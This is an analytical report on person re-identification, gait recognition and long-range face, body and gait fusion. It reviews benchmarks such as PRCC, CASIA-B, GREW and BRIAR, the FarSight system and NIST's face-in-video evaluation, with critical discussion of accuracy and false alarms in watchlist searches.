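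Results on CHIRLA are probably the best guide to performance at a new site, because neither SapiensID nor DIFFER was trained on any of its people or cameras. Each ranked the right person first in only about a third of searches, even with just 22 people to choose from and pictures sharp enough to show faces.

The ranking of SapiensID and DIFFER reverses between PRCC and LTCC. Dominguez-Dager and colleagues infer from this that the two networks use different cues. An experiment by Kim and colleagues gives this some support. They set all of SapiensID's body-point features to zero, then restored them one part at a time. With only the nose, eyes and mouth restored, mAP was 65.1% on PRCC and 11.8% on LTCC, compared with 72.6% and 17.8% once every part was restored. SapiensID therefore seems to depend heavily on the face, which helps it more on PRCC than on LTCC. However, features gathered at the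 nose can also contain information from elsewhere in the picture, because the network mixes information between patches before gathering the features.

The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two networks also differ in size. DIFFER's 31.6% on LTCC comes from a large pretrained network. Xiao and colleagues list a smaller version of DIFFER, built on the same kind of network as their own, at 15.6%. SapiensID, which also uses a base-size network, scores 17.8%, so there may be no reversal among networks of roughly equal size. The two methods also differ in training, since DIFFER trains a separate network for each dataset and SapiensID uses one network for all of them.

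The two networks make different mistakes. In CHIRLA's long-term test, a system that always chose the better result of the two would reach 50.1% at rank-1, compared with 35.5% for SapiensID alone. Dominguez-Dager and colleagues achieve much of this gain by having a VLM re-rank the candidates from both networks. But the different mistakes do not show which cues each network uses, because any two separately trained networks will sometimes disagree.

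### Whether a body network ignores the face

Re-ID networks train on pictures of whole people, including their faces. Metz, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification*, tested how much the faces matter for four networks trained on 1.9 million images of 4,788 people. They drew a black box over every face a detector found in PRCC and in HumanID, a collection of videos of people walking.

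Covering the face made all four networks less accurate on both datasets, by nearly every measure. The loss was larger on HumanID, the harder of the two, and smaller for the more accurate networks. Rank-1 and mAP fell more than rank-20, so the face seems to matter most for choosing between similar candidates. Dietlmeier, Antony and colleagues had earlier found that blurring faces made little difference, but people kept the same clothes in five of their six datasets, so clothing may have made up for the missing faces.

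The researchers then gave the body networks only cropped faces. They measured AUC, the probability that two pictures of one person get a higher similarity score than two pictures of different people. On faces cropped from PRCC, one body network had a higher AUC than a network built for face recognition. Two body networks also had a higher AUC than the face network on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of better-quality photographs. The body networks had therefore learned something about faces without being deliberately trained to. But they are poor substitutes for the face network, which was much better at retrieving the right person from the Labeled Faces in the Wild photographs.

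A supplier therefore cannot show that a system ignores faces just by saying it was trained for body recognition. Showing this requires covering the faces and measuring how the results change. The question matters little for much real footage, since the detector found no face in about 97% of DeepChange's images. MINER also reached 99.8% at rank-1 in a 2026 competition with overhead cameras that do not show faces, but people in that footage kept the same clothes.

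A network that seems to recognise people by their bodies may also be relying on their hair. Parsers often label the face and hair together as "head", so a method that masks clothes but keeps the head leaves the hairstyle visible. The network can then recognise someone in a new coat but fails after a haircut, a problem that He and Wan call the hairstyle shortcut. To discourage it, they used an image generator to give each person in the training pictures short, medium and long hair, and trained the network to treat all three versions as the same person.

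This change alone raised rank-1 accuracy on PRCC from 55.2% to 61.0%, about four times the gain from partial clothes erasing. Adding partial clothes erasing and a training rule that directs attention to the face and limbs and away from the hair raised accuracy to 65.1%. On LTCC, the full method improved rank-1 accuracy by only 1.5 points, from 40.1% to 41.6%.

The PRCC result suggests that the original network relied too much on hair, but the evidence is indirect, because more varied training pictures often improve a network whatever cues it relied on before. A clearer test would change only the hair in the query pictures and count how many matches fail. The remedy also makes the network rely more on the face, so it would not suit an operator who wants to avoid using facial information.

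### From the air and at up to 1,000 metres

Myers and colleagues tested four approaches on the BRIAR test set, which includes pictures taken from drones and at distances from close range to 1,000 metres. The gallery contained 858 people, of whom 367 appeared in the queries, always in different clothes. For each query, the researchers averaged the embeddings from a short stretch of video.

All four networks learned from the same collection of nearly two million images, which makes the comparison unusually fair:

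- NLCRIM uses a ResNet, an older type of network that builds up its description of an image from small neighbouring areas.
- LCRIM is the same network with an extra stage of training, in which it learns to predict 30 descriptions of the body, such as "broad shoulders" and "long legs", from ratings by human viewers.
- BIDDS uses a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and can relate any patch to any other.
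- Swin-BIDDS uses a type of transformer that compares patches within small windows. This takes less computation and makes larger input images affordable.

The table shows rank-1 and rank-20 accuracy.

| Queries | NLCRIM | LCRIM | BIDDS | Swin-BIDDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14.7% / 58.3% | 16.2% / 57.3% | 33.4% / 78.2% | 39.1% / 82.3% |
| Face included | 13.7% / 56.9% | 15.7% / 56.6% | 32.5% / 77.8% | 38.0% / 82.0% |
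| Face restricted | 13.4% / 54.7% | 14.3% / 53.5% | 29.5% / 75.2% | 33.9% / 78.6% |
| Long range | 10.6% / 50.4% | 11.9% / 49.1% | 25.5% / 70.2% | 28.3% / 73.8% |
| Drone | 13.7% / 54.7% | 18.2% / 54.1% | 35.7% / 79.3% | 40.5% / 80.1% |

The transformers were more than twice as accurate as the ResNets at rank-1 overall, and training with verbal descriptions made little difference. Most of Swin-BIDDS's lead over BIDDS came from its larger images. When both networks used images 224 pixels square, Swin-BIDDS led by only 0.7 points at rank-1. Enlarging its images to 384 pixels square added another 7.7 points.

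Swin-BIDDS was about four points less accurate when the face was restricted, so most of its accuracy on these queries came from something other than the face. It was about ten points less accurate at long range than across all queries. Drone footage looks no harder than the rest, but only 139 people appear in it, and the groups of queries differ in other ways. The long-range row combines many distances, so it does not give the accuracy at 1,000 metres.

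A system that places the right person in the top 20 of 858 about 82% of the time could help an investigator who has other evidence. Automatic alerts are much harder to get right. With a threshold that wrongly matches one in 1,000 pairs of different people, Swin-BIDDS accepted only 36% of true matches. A search for somebody who is not in the gallery would involve 858 comparisons and, if these were independent, would produce at least one false match about 58% of the time. A threshold ten times stricter reduces that to about 8%, but the network then accepts only 15% of true matches.

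Accuracy has since improved. Metz and colleagues built ECHO-BID on a larger transformer that had first learned to fill in hidden parts of ordinary images. On a later version of the BRIAR test, its best variant scored 69.5% at rank-1, compared with 50.6% for Swin-BIDDS. At the stricter threshold, it accepted 37.5% of true matches, up from 21.8% for Swin-BIDDS.

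## Recognising people by the way they walk

A gait recognition system that compares silhouettes can't confuse two strangers just because both are wearing red. But a coat can still change the silhouette by hiding the legs and making the wearer's build look different.

### From video to a match

A silhouette system first cuts the walker out of each frame. Silhouettes in older datasets came from background subtraction, which compares each frame with a picture of the empty scene and keeps whatever differs. This works well only if the camera stays still and the lighting doesn't change. Newer systems use a network that labels each pixel as person or background, or a parser that labels body parts, which the system then merges into one white shape on black.

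The system then crops each silhouette, centres it and scales it to a fixed size. *RobustGait* (Sayera, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a study of how poor footage affects gait recognition, used silhouettes 64 pixels high and 44 wide. Scaling is necessary because people look larger as they approach the camera. It also discards their height, so a tall person and a short person with the same proportions produce similar outlines.

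Next, a neural network calculates features from the silhouettes. Many systems divide these features into horizontal strips from head to feet and process each strip separately. A bag at the hip then affects the strips around the hip but not those covering the feet.

The features vary from frame to frame, so the system pools them over the walk, often by keeping the largest value of each feature. Suppose one feature is high when the feet are far apart, with values of 0.2, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.4 over four frames. Pooling keeps the 0.9, which roughly records how far the walker's legs open. The result does not depend on the order of the frames. Sayera and colleagues mostly used sequences of 30 frames. At 25 frames a second, that is 1.2 seconds, or about one gait cycle.

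The GaitSet network (2019) treats the frames as an unordered collection throughout. GaitPart (2020) and GaitGL (2021) compare neighbouring frames before pooling, so they can capture how fast a leg swings as well as how far.

The pooled features from all the strips form the embedding. As in any other re-ID search, the system then ranks the gallery by similarity to the query. Training commonly combines the same two losses, classification and triplet.

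### Silhouettes, skeletons and full video

DeepGaitV2, from 2023, is a deeper silhouette network that researchers often use as a baseline. Like other silhouette methods, it keeps the body's outline and how it changes, but loses everything inside the outline, such as an arm crossing the chest. Sayera and colleagues write that silhouette methods remain the usual choice in practice because they work on low-resolution video, don't need to estimate joint positions and generally take less computation.

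Skeleton methods estimate the positions of the main joints in each frame and compare how the joints move. Some also fit a three-dimensional model of the body. A skeleton contains almost no information about clothing or bulk, which is an advantage when someone puts on a coat. But these methods depend on accurate joint positions. If a distant walker's lower leg is only 15 pixels long, an error of three pixels at the knee can change its apparent angle by about 11 degrees.

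BigGait (2024) passes full-colour video frames through a large vision model trained on a broad collection of images, and a smaller network learns to extract features useful for gait from the output. This keeps detail inside the body's outline, such as an arm crossing the body, and does not require a separate program to cut out the silhouette. However, the features may also capture clothing. Sayera and colleagues note that systems trained on full-colour video often have difficulty separating gait from fabric texture and lighting.

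Other sensors avoid some of these problems. For *MMGait*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) recorded walkers with an ordinary camera, a depth camera, an infrared camera, a laser scanner and radar. Most of this equipment is rare on streets, so silhouettes from ordinary video are still the most relevant to surveillance.

### From the laboratory to the street

CASIA-B, from 2006, was the standard test for years. It contains recordings of 124 people walking indoors past 11 cameras, sometimes with a bag and sometimes in a coat. The gallery holds only normal walks, so the coat test measures whether a system can match someone in a coat to a recording of them without one.

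Later datasets use footage of ordinary pedestrians. *DPAGait* (2026), which tests a new method on several of them, describes Gait3D as containing footage of 4,000 people from 39 surveillance cameras. GREW has 26,345 people in 128,671 video sequences.

The table shows rank-1 accuracy. The CASIA-B scores come from Sayera and colleagues. The outdoor scores for the four older networks come from *Occluded Gait Recognition with Mixture of Experts* (2026). *Learning Geometric Invariance for Gait Recognition* (2026) is the source of the outdoor scores for RRS-Gait, a network designed to be less sensitive to changes such as scaling and rotation.

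| Network | CASIA-B, normal | CASIA-B, bag | CASIA-B, coat | Gait3D | GREW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GaitSet (2019) | 95.6% | 90.2% | 74.8% | 36.7% | 46.3% |
| GaitPart (2020) | 96.2% | 90.6% | 78.2% | 28.2% | 44.0% |
| GaitGL (2021) | 97.4% | 94.5% | 83.6% | 29.7% | 47.3% |
| GaitBase (2023) | 97.6% | 94.0% | 77.4% | 64.6% | 60.1% |
| RRS-Gait (2026) | – | – | – | 76.7% | 81.0% |

Laboratory scores were a poor guide to which network would do well outside the laboratory. GaitGL was the best of the older four at recognising people in coats, but on Gait3D it was less accurate than GaitSet, which is two years older and ignores the order of the frames. GaitBase was about as accurate as GaitGL on normal laboratory walks and more than twice as accurate on Gait3D.

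Harder footage explains only part of the drop in accuracy from CASIA-B to the street. The outdoor sets also contain thousands of people, compared with at most 124 in a CASIA-B search, and a larger gallery gives more strangers a chance to rank first.

Accuracy outdoors has improved a great deal since 2019, and networks were still improving in late 2026. *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition* (September 2026) introduces Origins, a family of networks that beat an earlier silhouette method by 6.1 percentage points on Gait3D, but the next-best method on GREW by only 0.8 points.

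Each of these networks was trained and tested on footage from the same dataset. In a harder test, Sayera and colleagues trained SwinGait, a network that combines local image features with a transformer, on CASIA-B and tested it on MEVID, which contains footage of 158 people from 33 cameras over 73 days. Rank-1 accuracy was 6.3%. Better training methods raised it to 9.2%, which is still far too low for a useful search. A network trained on GREW would probably do better.

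### View, bags, coats, speed, shoes and time

A side view of a person walking shows the legs opening and closing. In a front view the legs largely overlap and stride length is hard to judge, though the width of the body and some sideways sway are visible. Matching the two views therefore means comparing different evidence about the same walk. Networks learn to do this from people filmed at many angles, as in CASIA-B. In the outdoor datasets, distance, lighting and clothing vary along with the angle, so it is hard to tell from the scores how much the angle alone reduces accuracy.

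Bags are a fairly small problem in the laboratory. In the table, carrying a bag lowers the accuracy of the four older networks by 3 to 6 percentage points, compared with 14 to 21 for wearing a coat.

The CCPG dataset, with 200 people, separates clothing changes into finer categories. In Sayera and colleagues' tests, GaitBase reached 72.1% when people changed their whole outfit, 75.3% when they changed only the top and 77.2% when they changed only the bottom half. Although trousers cover the part of the body that moves most, changing them did slightly less harm than changing the top, probably because a jacket alters the outline more.

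Changes in footwear and speed alter the walk itself, which can make a person harder to recognise even when clothing plays no part. The Royal Society's *Walk this way* describes a study of the forces that more than 700 people from several countries applied to the ground. Accuracy ranged from 52% to 100% across the tests and depended on shoes, speed and body mass, and partly on how these combined. Models trained on people in their own shoes were at least 89% accurate. The study used sensors underfoot, so its figures do not apply to video.

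The effect of time is harder to isolate. Matovski and colleagues' tunnel study kept clothing constant and found only a small loss in recognition performance over nine months. In a dataset such as MEVID, people also change clothes and appear on different cameras, so any effect of time is mixed up with those changes.

### Whether gait is unique

*Gait recognition*, an overview from the engineering association IEEE, describes walking patterns as individual enough to be a stable identifier. In *Pattern analysis using lower body human walking data to identify the gaitprint*, Wiles, Kim and colleagues (2024) explicitly compare gait to fingerprints and study walking with motion sensors worn on the body.

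People walk differently from one another, but that doesn't mean each person's gait is unique. Even at the 99.71% accuracy of Park and colleagues' motion-capture study, a search of 10,000 strangers would produce about 29 false matches, if errors were equally common for matching and non-matching pairs. Silhouettes from a street camera would probably produce many more. Gait could be distinctive enough to shorten a list of suspects but not to identify one person in a city.

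Gait stability also varies between people. Older people's gait fluctuates significantly more from walk to walk than younger people's, according to Biometric Update's report on work with wearable sensors, *Researchers improve gait biometrics recognition rates for older people*. Illness may change gait too, since *The Way You Walk Could Reveal Clues to Your Liver* (Öz, 2026) reports links between movement and sleep, diabetes and liver health.

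It seems reasonable to treat gait as fairly stable in healthy adults over months, but its stability over years is much less certain. If a system fails to recognise someone after two years, the person's walk may have changed, or they may only be wearing different clothing, such as a longer coat.

### Poor silhouettes and bad weather

These methods assume a good silhouette. Sayera and colleagues replaced the original silhouettes in three datasets with ones from several modern segmentation and parsing networks, then measured how well gait networks performed on each version.

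DeepGaitV2's accuracy on CASIA-B depended on which program cut people's silhouettes out of the picture. For people in coats, accuracy was 78.5% with the original silhouettes, 75.4% with those from a parser called M2FP, and 48.2% with those from another parser, CDGNet. For normal walks, it fell less, from 97.3% with the original silhouettes to 88.8% with CDGNet's.

The researchers judged silhouette quality by intersection over union, the area that two silhouettes share divided by the total area they cover. They found that silhouettes with higher scores generally gave better recognition. However, the reference silhouettes came with each dataset, and those in CASIA-B were made by old background subtraction, so the CASIA-B scores measure agreement with those silhouettes, whether or not they were accurate.

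High agreement scores for silhouettes do not guarantee good recognition. On SUSTech1K, an outdoor dataset of 1,050 people, M2FP's silhouettes scored 0.99 out of 1 for agreement. But when people changed clothes, DeepGaitV2's accuracy was 51.4% with these silhouettes, compared with 76.9% with the original ones. Perhaps the small area of disagreement was along the edges of the clothes, where it mattered most.

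This makes it hard to compare scores from different papers. *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition* presents Origins' score of 64.8% on a clothing test, apparently also on SUSTech1K, as a remarkable result. Sayera and colleagues' scores for the older DeepGaitV2 on their version of the test range from 45.6% to 76.9%, depending on the silhouettes. Accuracy also drops when a network trained on silhouettes from one program has to match silhouettes from another. An operator who updates the segmentation software may therefore have to retrain the gait network and reprocess the gallery.

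To test gait recognition on bad footage, Sayera and colleagues added 15 kinds of damage to the original video, each at five levels of severity, before extracting the silhouettes. Earlier tests had often damaged the silhouettes directly, for example by erasing parts of them, which leaves out the strange shapes a segmentation network can produce from damaged video. They damaged only the queries and left the gallery clean.

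The table shows DeepGaitV2's rank-1 accuracy on CASIA-B, averaged over normal walks, bags and coats. It was 86.5% on undamaged video.

| Damage | Mildest | Middle level | Most severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low light | 86.1% | 86.6% | 86.5% |
| Snow | 72.1% | 66.5% | 72.1% |
| Rain | 83.4% | 25.2% | 2.3% |
| Fog | 47.3% | 23.1% | 2.8% |
| Out-of-focus blur | 66.5% | 2.7% | 1.8% |

Sayera and colleagues conclude that weather and lighting do only modest harm compared with blur and other camera faults, which is true on average but misleading for rain and fog. DeepGaitV2 averaged 54% accuracy across all the weather and lighting tests, but it scored 86% in low light and 22% in fog. Even the mildest fog nearly halved its accuracy.

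However, the researchers added artificial weather to indoor video. The heaviest snow harmed recognition no more than the lightest, so the levels do not correspond neatly to real conditions. The researchers also acknowledge that the most severe levels degrade the video enough to make meaningful testing difficult. The middle levels are probably more informative, and rain and fog still seriously impair recognition at those levels.

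Objects that hide part of the walker cause smaller but consistent losses. In *Occluded Gait Recognition with Mixture of Experts*, GaitBase averaged 83.9% with nothing in the way and between 74.4% and 78.3% when the walker was partly hidden, depending on the obstruction.

Training SwinGait on damaged silhouettes raised its accuracy on damaged silhouettes of normal walks from 66.4% to 76.3%, but lowered its accuracy on clean video of people in coats from 62.1% to 46.1%. Another method, which trains a copy of the network to give damaged silhouettes the same embeddings that the original gives clean ones, changed both accuracies less. It reached 71.3% on the damaged walks and 57.0% on the clean video of people in coats. An operator with mostly clear indoor footage might reasonably prefer the original network.

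### Movement or outline

A silhouette video shows both a person's body shape and how they move, so we cannot tell from a network's high accuracy which of the two it uses.

GaitSet ignores the order of the frames but recognises 95.6% of normal walks on CASIA-B, within two percentage points of networks that use order. Sayera and colleagues found that it also handles missing and frozen frames better than most of the networks that depend on order. These results suggest that much of the useful information is in the individual outlines. Without the order, GaitSet cannot directly measure how quickly a leg swings or which movement follows which, but the outlines still record some of the walk, such as how far the legs open and how far the body leans.

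The drop in accuracy when people wear coats also suggests that gait recognition networks don't rely purely on movement. A coat usually changes a person's outline far more than their walk, so a network that used only movement should lose little accuracy.

The basketball study by Lei and colleagues, from July 2026, examined the question more directly, using about 38 free-throw clips of each of its 120 players. The clips averaged 1.71 seconds. Free throws suit this purpose because every player goes through the same sequence of phases at a similar level of skill. The researchers removed the background from every clip and scaled the players to a common size, so neither the arena nor a player's height could reveal who the player was.

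The researchers retrained three video networks designed to recognise actions so that they recognised players instead. They trained each network separately on full pictures and on silhouettes, and also trained one of them, MViTv2, on skeletons. When training and test clips showed the same range of jerseys, every version did well. The networks named the right player in 97.5% to 98.6% of clips with full pictures and 95.5% to 98.4% with silhouettes.

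The researchers then split the clips so that each player wore different jerseys in training and in testing. In the table, top-1 is the share of clips for which the classifier's first choice is the right player. Rank-1 comes from a search using the same network's embeddings.

| Network | Full pictures, top-1 | Silhouettes, top-1 | Full pictures, rank-1 | Silhouettes, rank-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
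| MViTv2 | 5.3% | 89.1% | 84.9% | 92.6% |
| VideoMAEV2 | 1.3% | 84.4% | 89.7% | 90.9% |
| UniFormerV2 | 22.9% | 88.8% | 85.7% | 92.9% |

The skeleton version of MViTv2 was the most accurate, at 94.0%. With 120 players, guessing would be right 0.8% of the time, so one full-picture classifier was barely better than chance. The full pictures contained all the movement visible in the silhouettes, so the full-picture classifiers must have failed because they had learned to rely on something else, most likely the jersey.

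The rank-1 scores are harder to interpret. A classifier has to connect a new jersey with a player it learned in an old one, but the search compares test clips with each other, and two clips of a player may show the same jersey. A network that recognises only jerseys could then still rank the right player first. The full-picture networks' mean average precision was 55% to 60%, much lower than their rank-1 scores, while silhouettes reached 75% to 86%. Full pictures were therefore clearly worse for finding all of a player's clips, but the study does not show that full-picture search fails when clothes change. A better test would require the query and gallery clips to show different jerseys.

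It is also unclear how well specialised gait networks would perform with new jerseys. With familiar jerseys, BigGait reached 99.5% from full pictures and DeepGaitV2 reached 99.7% from silhouettes, but Lei and colleagues do not report either network's score on the new-jersey test.

Silhouettes still show build, so Lei and colleagues tried to weaken that cue by shrinking each silhouette and enlarging it again, which blurred the edges but left the movement intact. Top-1 accuracy fell by only 0.9 to 3.4 points on the test with familiar jerseys. They take this as evidence that the networks do not depend on fixed body shape, since the blur should have reduced accuracy more if the networks relied on precise contours. But a blurred silhouette still shows long legs, broad shoulders or a heavy build, so the test rules out little beyond reliance on fine edges.

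In the single-frame test, a network that saw only the first silhouette of each clip named the right player 77.2% of the time. Given several silhouettes as separate still images, it reached 90.4%, compared with 95.5% to 98.4% for the video networks. Most of the information needed to recognise these players was therefore available without movement. Some of it may be posture, which is a habit rather than a fixed feature of the body, since players differ in how they stand before they shoot. The video networks' higher accuracy suggests that movement helps, but they also differ from the image network in design, so the gap is not an exact measure of how much.

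Maps of the pixels that influenced the networks suggest that movement plays a role. For networks given the full picture, the most influential pixels were on jerseys and faces throughout the clip. For networks given only silhouettes, they shifted from the back and legs to the arms as the shot developed, and the order was the same from a different camera angle. The moving limbs also mattered most to a full-picture network trained on a separate task, distinguishing free throws from three-point shots. Full-picture networks can evidently use movement, but they tend not to when a jersey makes the player easier to identify.

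That last finding probably applies to pedestrians as well, since networks can rely on clothes just as easily on the street, but the accuracy figures do not. Professional players have practised free throws for years and may repeat them more consistently than most people walk. They take them in shorts, in full view of television cameras. Lei and colleagues also ran tests on 40 players not seen in training, and networks using silhouettes or skeletons mostly did better than those using full pictures. Recognising thousands of strangers in winter coats would still be much harder.

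### The gait system in the news in July 2026

On 8 July 2026, the technology site Digital Trends reported on a new gait system that could help security cameras when faces are blurred, hidden or too small (Vargas, 2026, *AI security cameras may soon recognize your walk*). On the same day, the Spanish-language article *Desarrollan sistema que identifica personas por su forma de caminar* (RedUSERS, 2026) described a system called SKDMap-Net and linked to a paper from the academic publisher Inderscience. Both reports are probably about the same system, given their shared date and subject.

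SKDMap-Net is a skeleton method that finds key points on the body, calculates the position of each joint, and uses the joints' angles, speed and acceleration. RedUSERS reports that SKDMap-Net can separate these from the effects of clothing and camera angle. If an object hides part of the body, the system gives more weight to the visible parts, so the arms count for more when the legs are hidden. This would be useful in a crowd, but less so for someone pushing a pram or looking at a phone, because they hardly swing their arms.

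RedUSERS reports an accuracy of 95.8% under one testing scheme and 83.7% under another, an improvement of 12 to 25% over other models. It does not name the dataset or explain the two schemes, so the figures are hard to interpret. An accuracy of 95.8% would be about the same as that of GaitSet, from 2019, on normal laboratory walks, but on GREW it would be a major advance, almost 15 points above RRS-Gait.

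## Combining face, body and gait at long range

A distant camera may record a blurred face for a second and a few strides, and neither may be enough for a match. Some systems therefore compare face, body and gait separately and combine the results, a method called fusion. Much of the published work on fusion at long range comes from BRIAR (Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range), a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community.

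### The BRIAR programme and its footage

BRIAR began in November 2021 to develop software that can identify people from 300 metres or more, through turbulent air, and from watchtowers and drones that look down at 20 degrees or more. IARPA's programme page, *BRIAR*, lists counterterrorism, border security, military force protection and infrastructure protection as intended uses. In Biometric Update's *Whole-body biometric recognition*, Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union argues that a system for any high or distant camera implies routine use on civilians.

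The programme's planned 48 months ended around November 2025. As of December 2026, the programme page still lists two development teams, from Michigan State University and the company Systems & Technology Research, and has no notice of a closure, extension or transfer to another agency. Researchers are still using the BRIAR footage. *AttriBE* (2026) examines which personal attributes body embeddings contain, using data from 2,077 people in BRIAR. *TransFIRA+* (November 2026) tests face and body matching on the footage.

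*Expanding on the BRIAR Dataset* (Cornett, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) describes the first four collections. They contain 3,450 hours of video and over 475,000 images of 1,760 people, all of whom agreed to take part. Cameras filmed from up to 1,000 metres away and at angles of up to 50 degrees. In a ten-metre square outdoors, the volunteers stood, wandered, pretended to use a phone, stacked boxes and carried a weighted backpack. The fourth collection, near Chicago in January 2023, added snow, which damaged some equipment, and an indoor mock street where people bought snacks with fake money.

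In BRIAR, each person wears different clothes in the outdoor queries and the indoor gallery. But *Long-Range Biometric Identification in Real World Scenarios* (Aykac, Brogan and colleagues, 2024) reports that each volunteer took part for only one day. BRIAR therefore doesn't test whether systems can recognize someone after a haircut, an injury or the passage of months.

### How FarSight processes a clip

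*Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version of FarSight, the system led by Michigan State University.

One network detects bodies and faces, and a second must confirm each body because the first sometimes misclassified objects such as traffic cones as people. A tracker then follows each person through the clip and stores samples of their appearance, so it can restore the correct labels after two people cross paths.

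The next step corrects for turbulence, in which pockets of warm and cool air bend light by different amounts, blurring and warping a distant image. FarSight uses a network trained on clean pictures to which the researchers had added simulated distortion. They trained it together with a face recognition network to make it less likely to add false facial details. On an earlier version of the BRIAR test, correction reduced the false negative identification rate (FNIR) for faces from 52.4% to 49.9% and left rank-20 accuracy almost unchanged. FarSight corrects only the cropped faces, so this step does not improve recognition by gait or body shape.

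Three networks then produce separate embeddings: 512 numbers for the face, 8,192 for gait and 2,048 for body shape. The gait network is BigGait. The body network learned partly from contrasting descriptions such as "muscular" and "slender". Together the embeddings take up only about 41 kilobytes per person. The system processes high-definition video at seven frames a second, well below the 25 or more that many cameras record.

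Finally, FarSight compares each embedding with the gallery and combines the three sets of scores. *A Quality-Guided Mixture of Score-Fusion Experts Framework for Human Recognition* (2025) introduced the method. A small network estimates the quality of the face as a weight *w* between 0 and 1. In simplified form, the combined score is

*w* × (score that favours the face) + (1 − *w*) × (score that favours body and gait)

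Suppose a candidate's face score is 0.9 and the other score is 0.5. If the face image is clear and the face score has a weight of 0.8, the combined score is 0.82. If the image is poor and the weight drops to 0.1, the combined score is 0.54.

On clips with visible faces, quality weighting cut FNIR to 42.9%, from 49.1% with a simpler combination. For clips without a usable face, Liu and colleagues report only verification results, which improved by half a percentage point. Visual quality is also an imperfect guide to usefulness. *TransFIRA+* reports that many BRIAR frames look badly degraded but remain recognisable to modern networks.

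### Results with and without a usable face

The table shows results for clips filmed from long range, from raised cameras or from drones. FNIR is the share of people in the gallery whom the system misses at a threshold that gives a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 1%.

| Cue | No usable face, rank-20 | No usable face, FNIR | Face visible, rank-20 | Face visible, FNIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
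| Face | 42.9% | 82.5% | 80.0% | 57.1% |
| Gait | 90.6% | 78.3% | 93.2% | 75.9% |
| Body shape | 79.1% | 86.6% | 82.9% | 83.1% |
| All three | 91.0% | 69.3% | 95.5% | 44.9% |
| All three, earlier FarSight | 62.0% | 91.1% | 77.7% | 79.2% |

"No usable face" means the face is hidden, turned away or too small, with a head less than 20 pixels high. These clips can still contain facial information. The face network alone put the right person in the top 20 in 42.9% of these searches, while guessing would succeed about 2% of the time.

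The 90.6% for gait also needs careful interpretation, because BigGait receives colour pictures of the whole person. Build and hair may contribute to the result as well as movement, and hair would usually have looked the same in footage from a single day.

Without a usable face, adding the other cues to gait raised rank-20 accuracy by only 0.4 points but reduced FNIR by nine points. This is probably because strangers who walk like the wanted person usually have a different build, so combining the cues lowers their scores. Those lower scores affect the match threshold more than whether the wanted person ranks in the top 20.

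### Why the two measures disagree

Each search covered a gallery of about 883 people. A search counts as a success at rank 20 if the right person is among the 20 highest scorers, the top 2.3% of the gallery, no matter how low that person's score is.

An open-set search should return no one if the person is not in the gallery. At an FPIR of 1%, 99 out of 100 people who are not in the gallery must score below the threshold against all 883 entries. If the comparisons were independent, only about one in 88,000 could produce a false match. The threshold therefore has to be very high, and many correct matches fall below it.

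In FarSight's published examples, verification uses a threshold of 0.79, which allows one false match in 1,000 comparisons, and open-set search uses 1.16. A correct pair that scores 1.0 would pass verification but fail the open-set search, even if it ranked first in the gallery.

Training can narrow the gap a little. Liu and colleagues trained the gait network on simulated searches in which some people were missing from the gallery. On the earlier BRIAR test, the network's FNIR fell from 79.7% to 77.4%, while its rank-20 accuracy stayed at 98.7%.

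### A live watchlist search

Suppose cameras film 50,000 passers-by without a usable face, and ten of them are on a watchlist. The system searches once for each person, with the error rates from the BRIAR test:

49,990 × 0.01 ≈ 500 false alarms

10 × (1 − 0.693) ≈ 3 correct alarms

The system misses the other seven. Only about one in 164 of its alarms is correct, although it ranks the right person in the top 20 in 91% of closed-set searches.

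The calculation assumes one search per person. If five cameras each ran a search, about 2,450 people would trigger at least one false alarm. The system would find eight of the ten wanted people if its errors were independent, but they would not be, since one long coat could make all five searches fail.

It also assumes that the error rates carry over to the site, which is probably optimistic. The BRIAR gallery holds an average of 90 photographs and 12 videos per person, mostly from controlled indoor sessions. A police watchlist might have one face photograph per person, which can't be used to match gait. Aykac and colleagues acknowledge that reference data for body and gait are much scarcer than for faces. People in a crowd also block one another from view, whereas most BRIAR clips show one person at a time.

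The number of false alarms also depends on the size of the watchlist. The 1% rate applies to a list of about 883 people, ten of whom happen to pass the camera. If the threshold stayed the same and comparisons were independent, a list of only those ten people would produce about six false alarms, and a list of 10,000 would produce about 5,400.

An operator can use other information to improve the odds that an alarm is correct. In the next table, the narrowed search covers 1,000 people present at the relevant time and place, including all ten on the list. The hypothetical second check keeps 90% of correct alarms and 5% of false ones.

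| Search | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,000, no usable face | 500 | 3.1 | 0.6% |
| All 50,000, face visible | 500 | 5.5 | 1.1% |
| Narrowed to 1,000, no usable face | 10 | 3.1 | 24% |
| All 50,000, then a second check | 25 | 2.8 | 10% |
| Narrowed to 1,000, then a second check | 0.5 | 2.8 | 85% |

The second check has to use different evidence, such as a ticket or a number plate, because a reviewer who looks at the same blurred clip may confuse the same two people. Neither remedy recovers the seven people the system missed, although with only 1,000 people to consider, the operator could accept a lower threshold.

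Narrowing can also change the kind of search. If an investigator knows that a woman used one station entrance within a particular hour, her picture can be the query and the few hundred people filmed there can be the gallery. The system then needs no threshold, and the rank-20 figure becomes more relevant. That figure would probably still be lower than 91%, because footage from the entrance would be poorer than BRIAR's indoor recordings.

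### The NIST comparison

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested FarSight on BRIAR footage in its Face in Video Evaluation. At an FPIR of 1%, FarSight missed 32% of people in the gallery. The system from Systems & Technology Research missed 54%, and two leading commercial systems missed 53% and 66%.

FarSight's result in NIST's face-in-video evaluation is good evidence about its face recognition, but not about how well it combines face, body and gait. Liu and colleagues write that the gallery had one frontal photograph of each person, so there was no recorded walk to compare. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) also lists body and gait recognition as outside the evaluation's scope. Biometric Update therefore seems to be wrong in describing the evaluation as a test of full-body recognition.

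The 32% is also much lower than the 57.1% that FarSight's face network missed in its developers' own test. NIST's gallery was smaller, at about 559 people, and included pictures resembling mugshots, which may explain much of the difference. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) states that IARPA partly funded the evaluation, but NIST ran the software itself.

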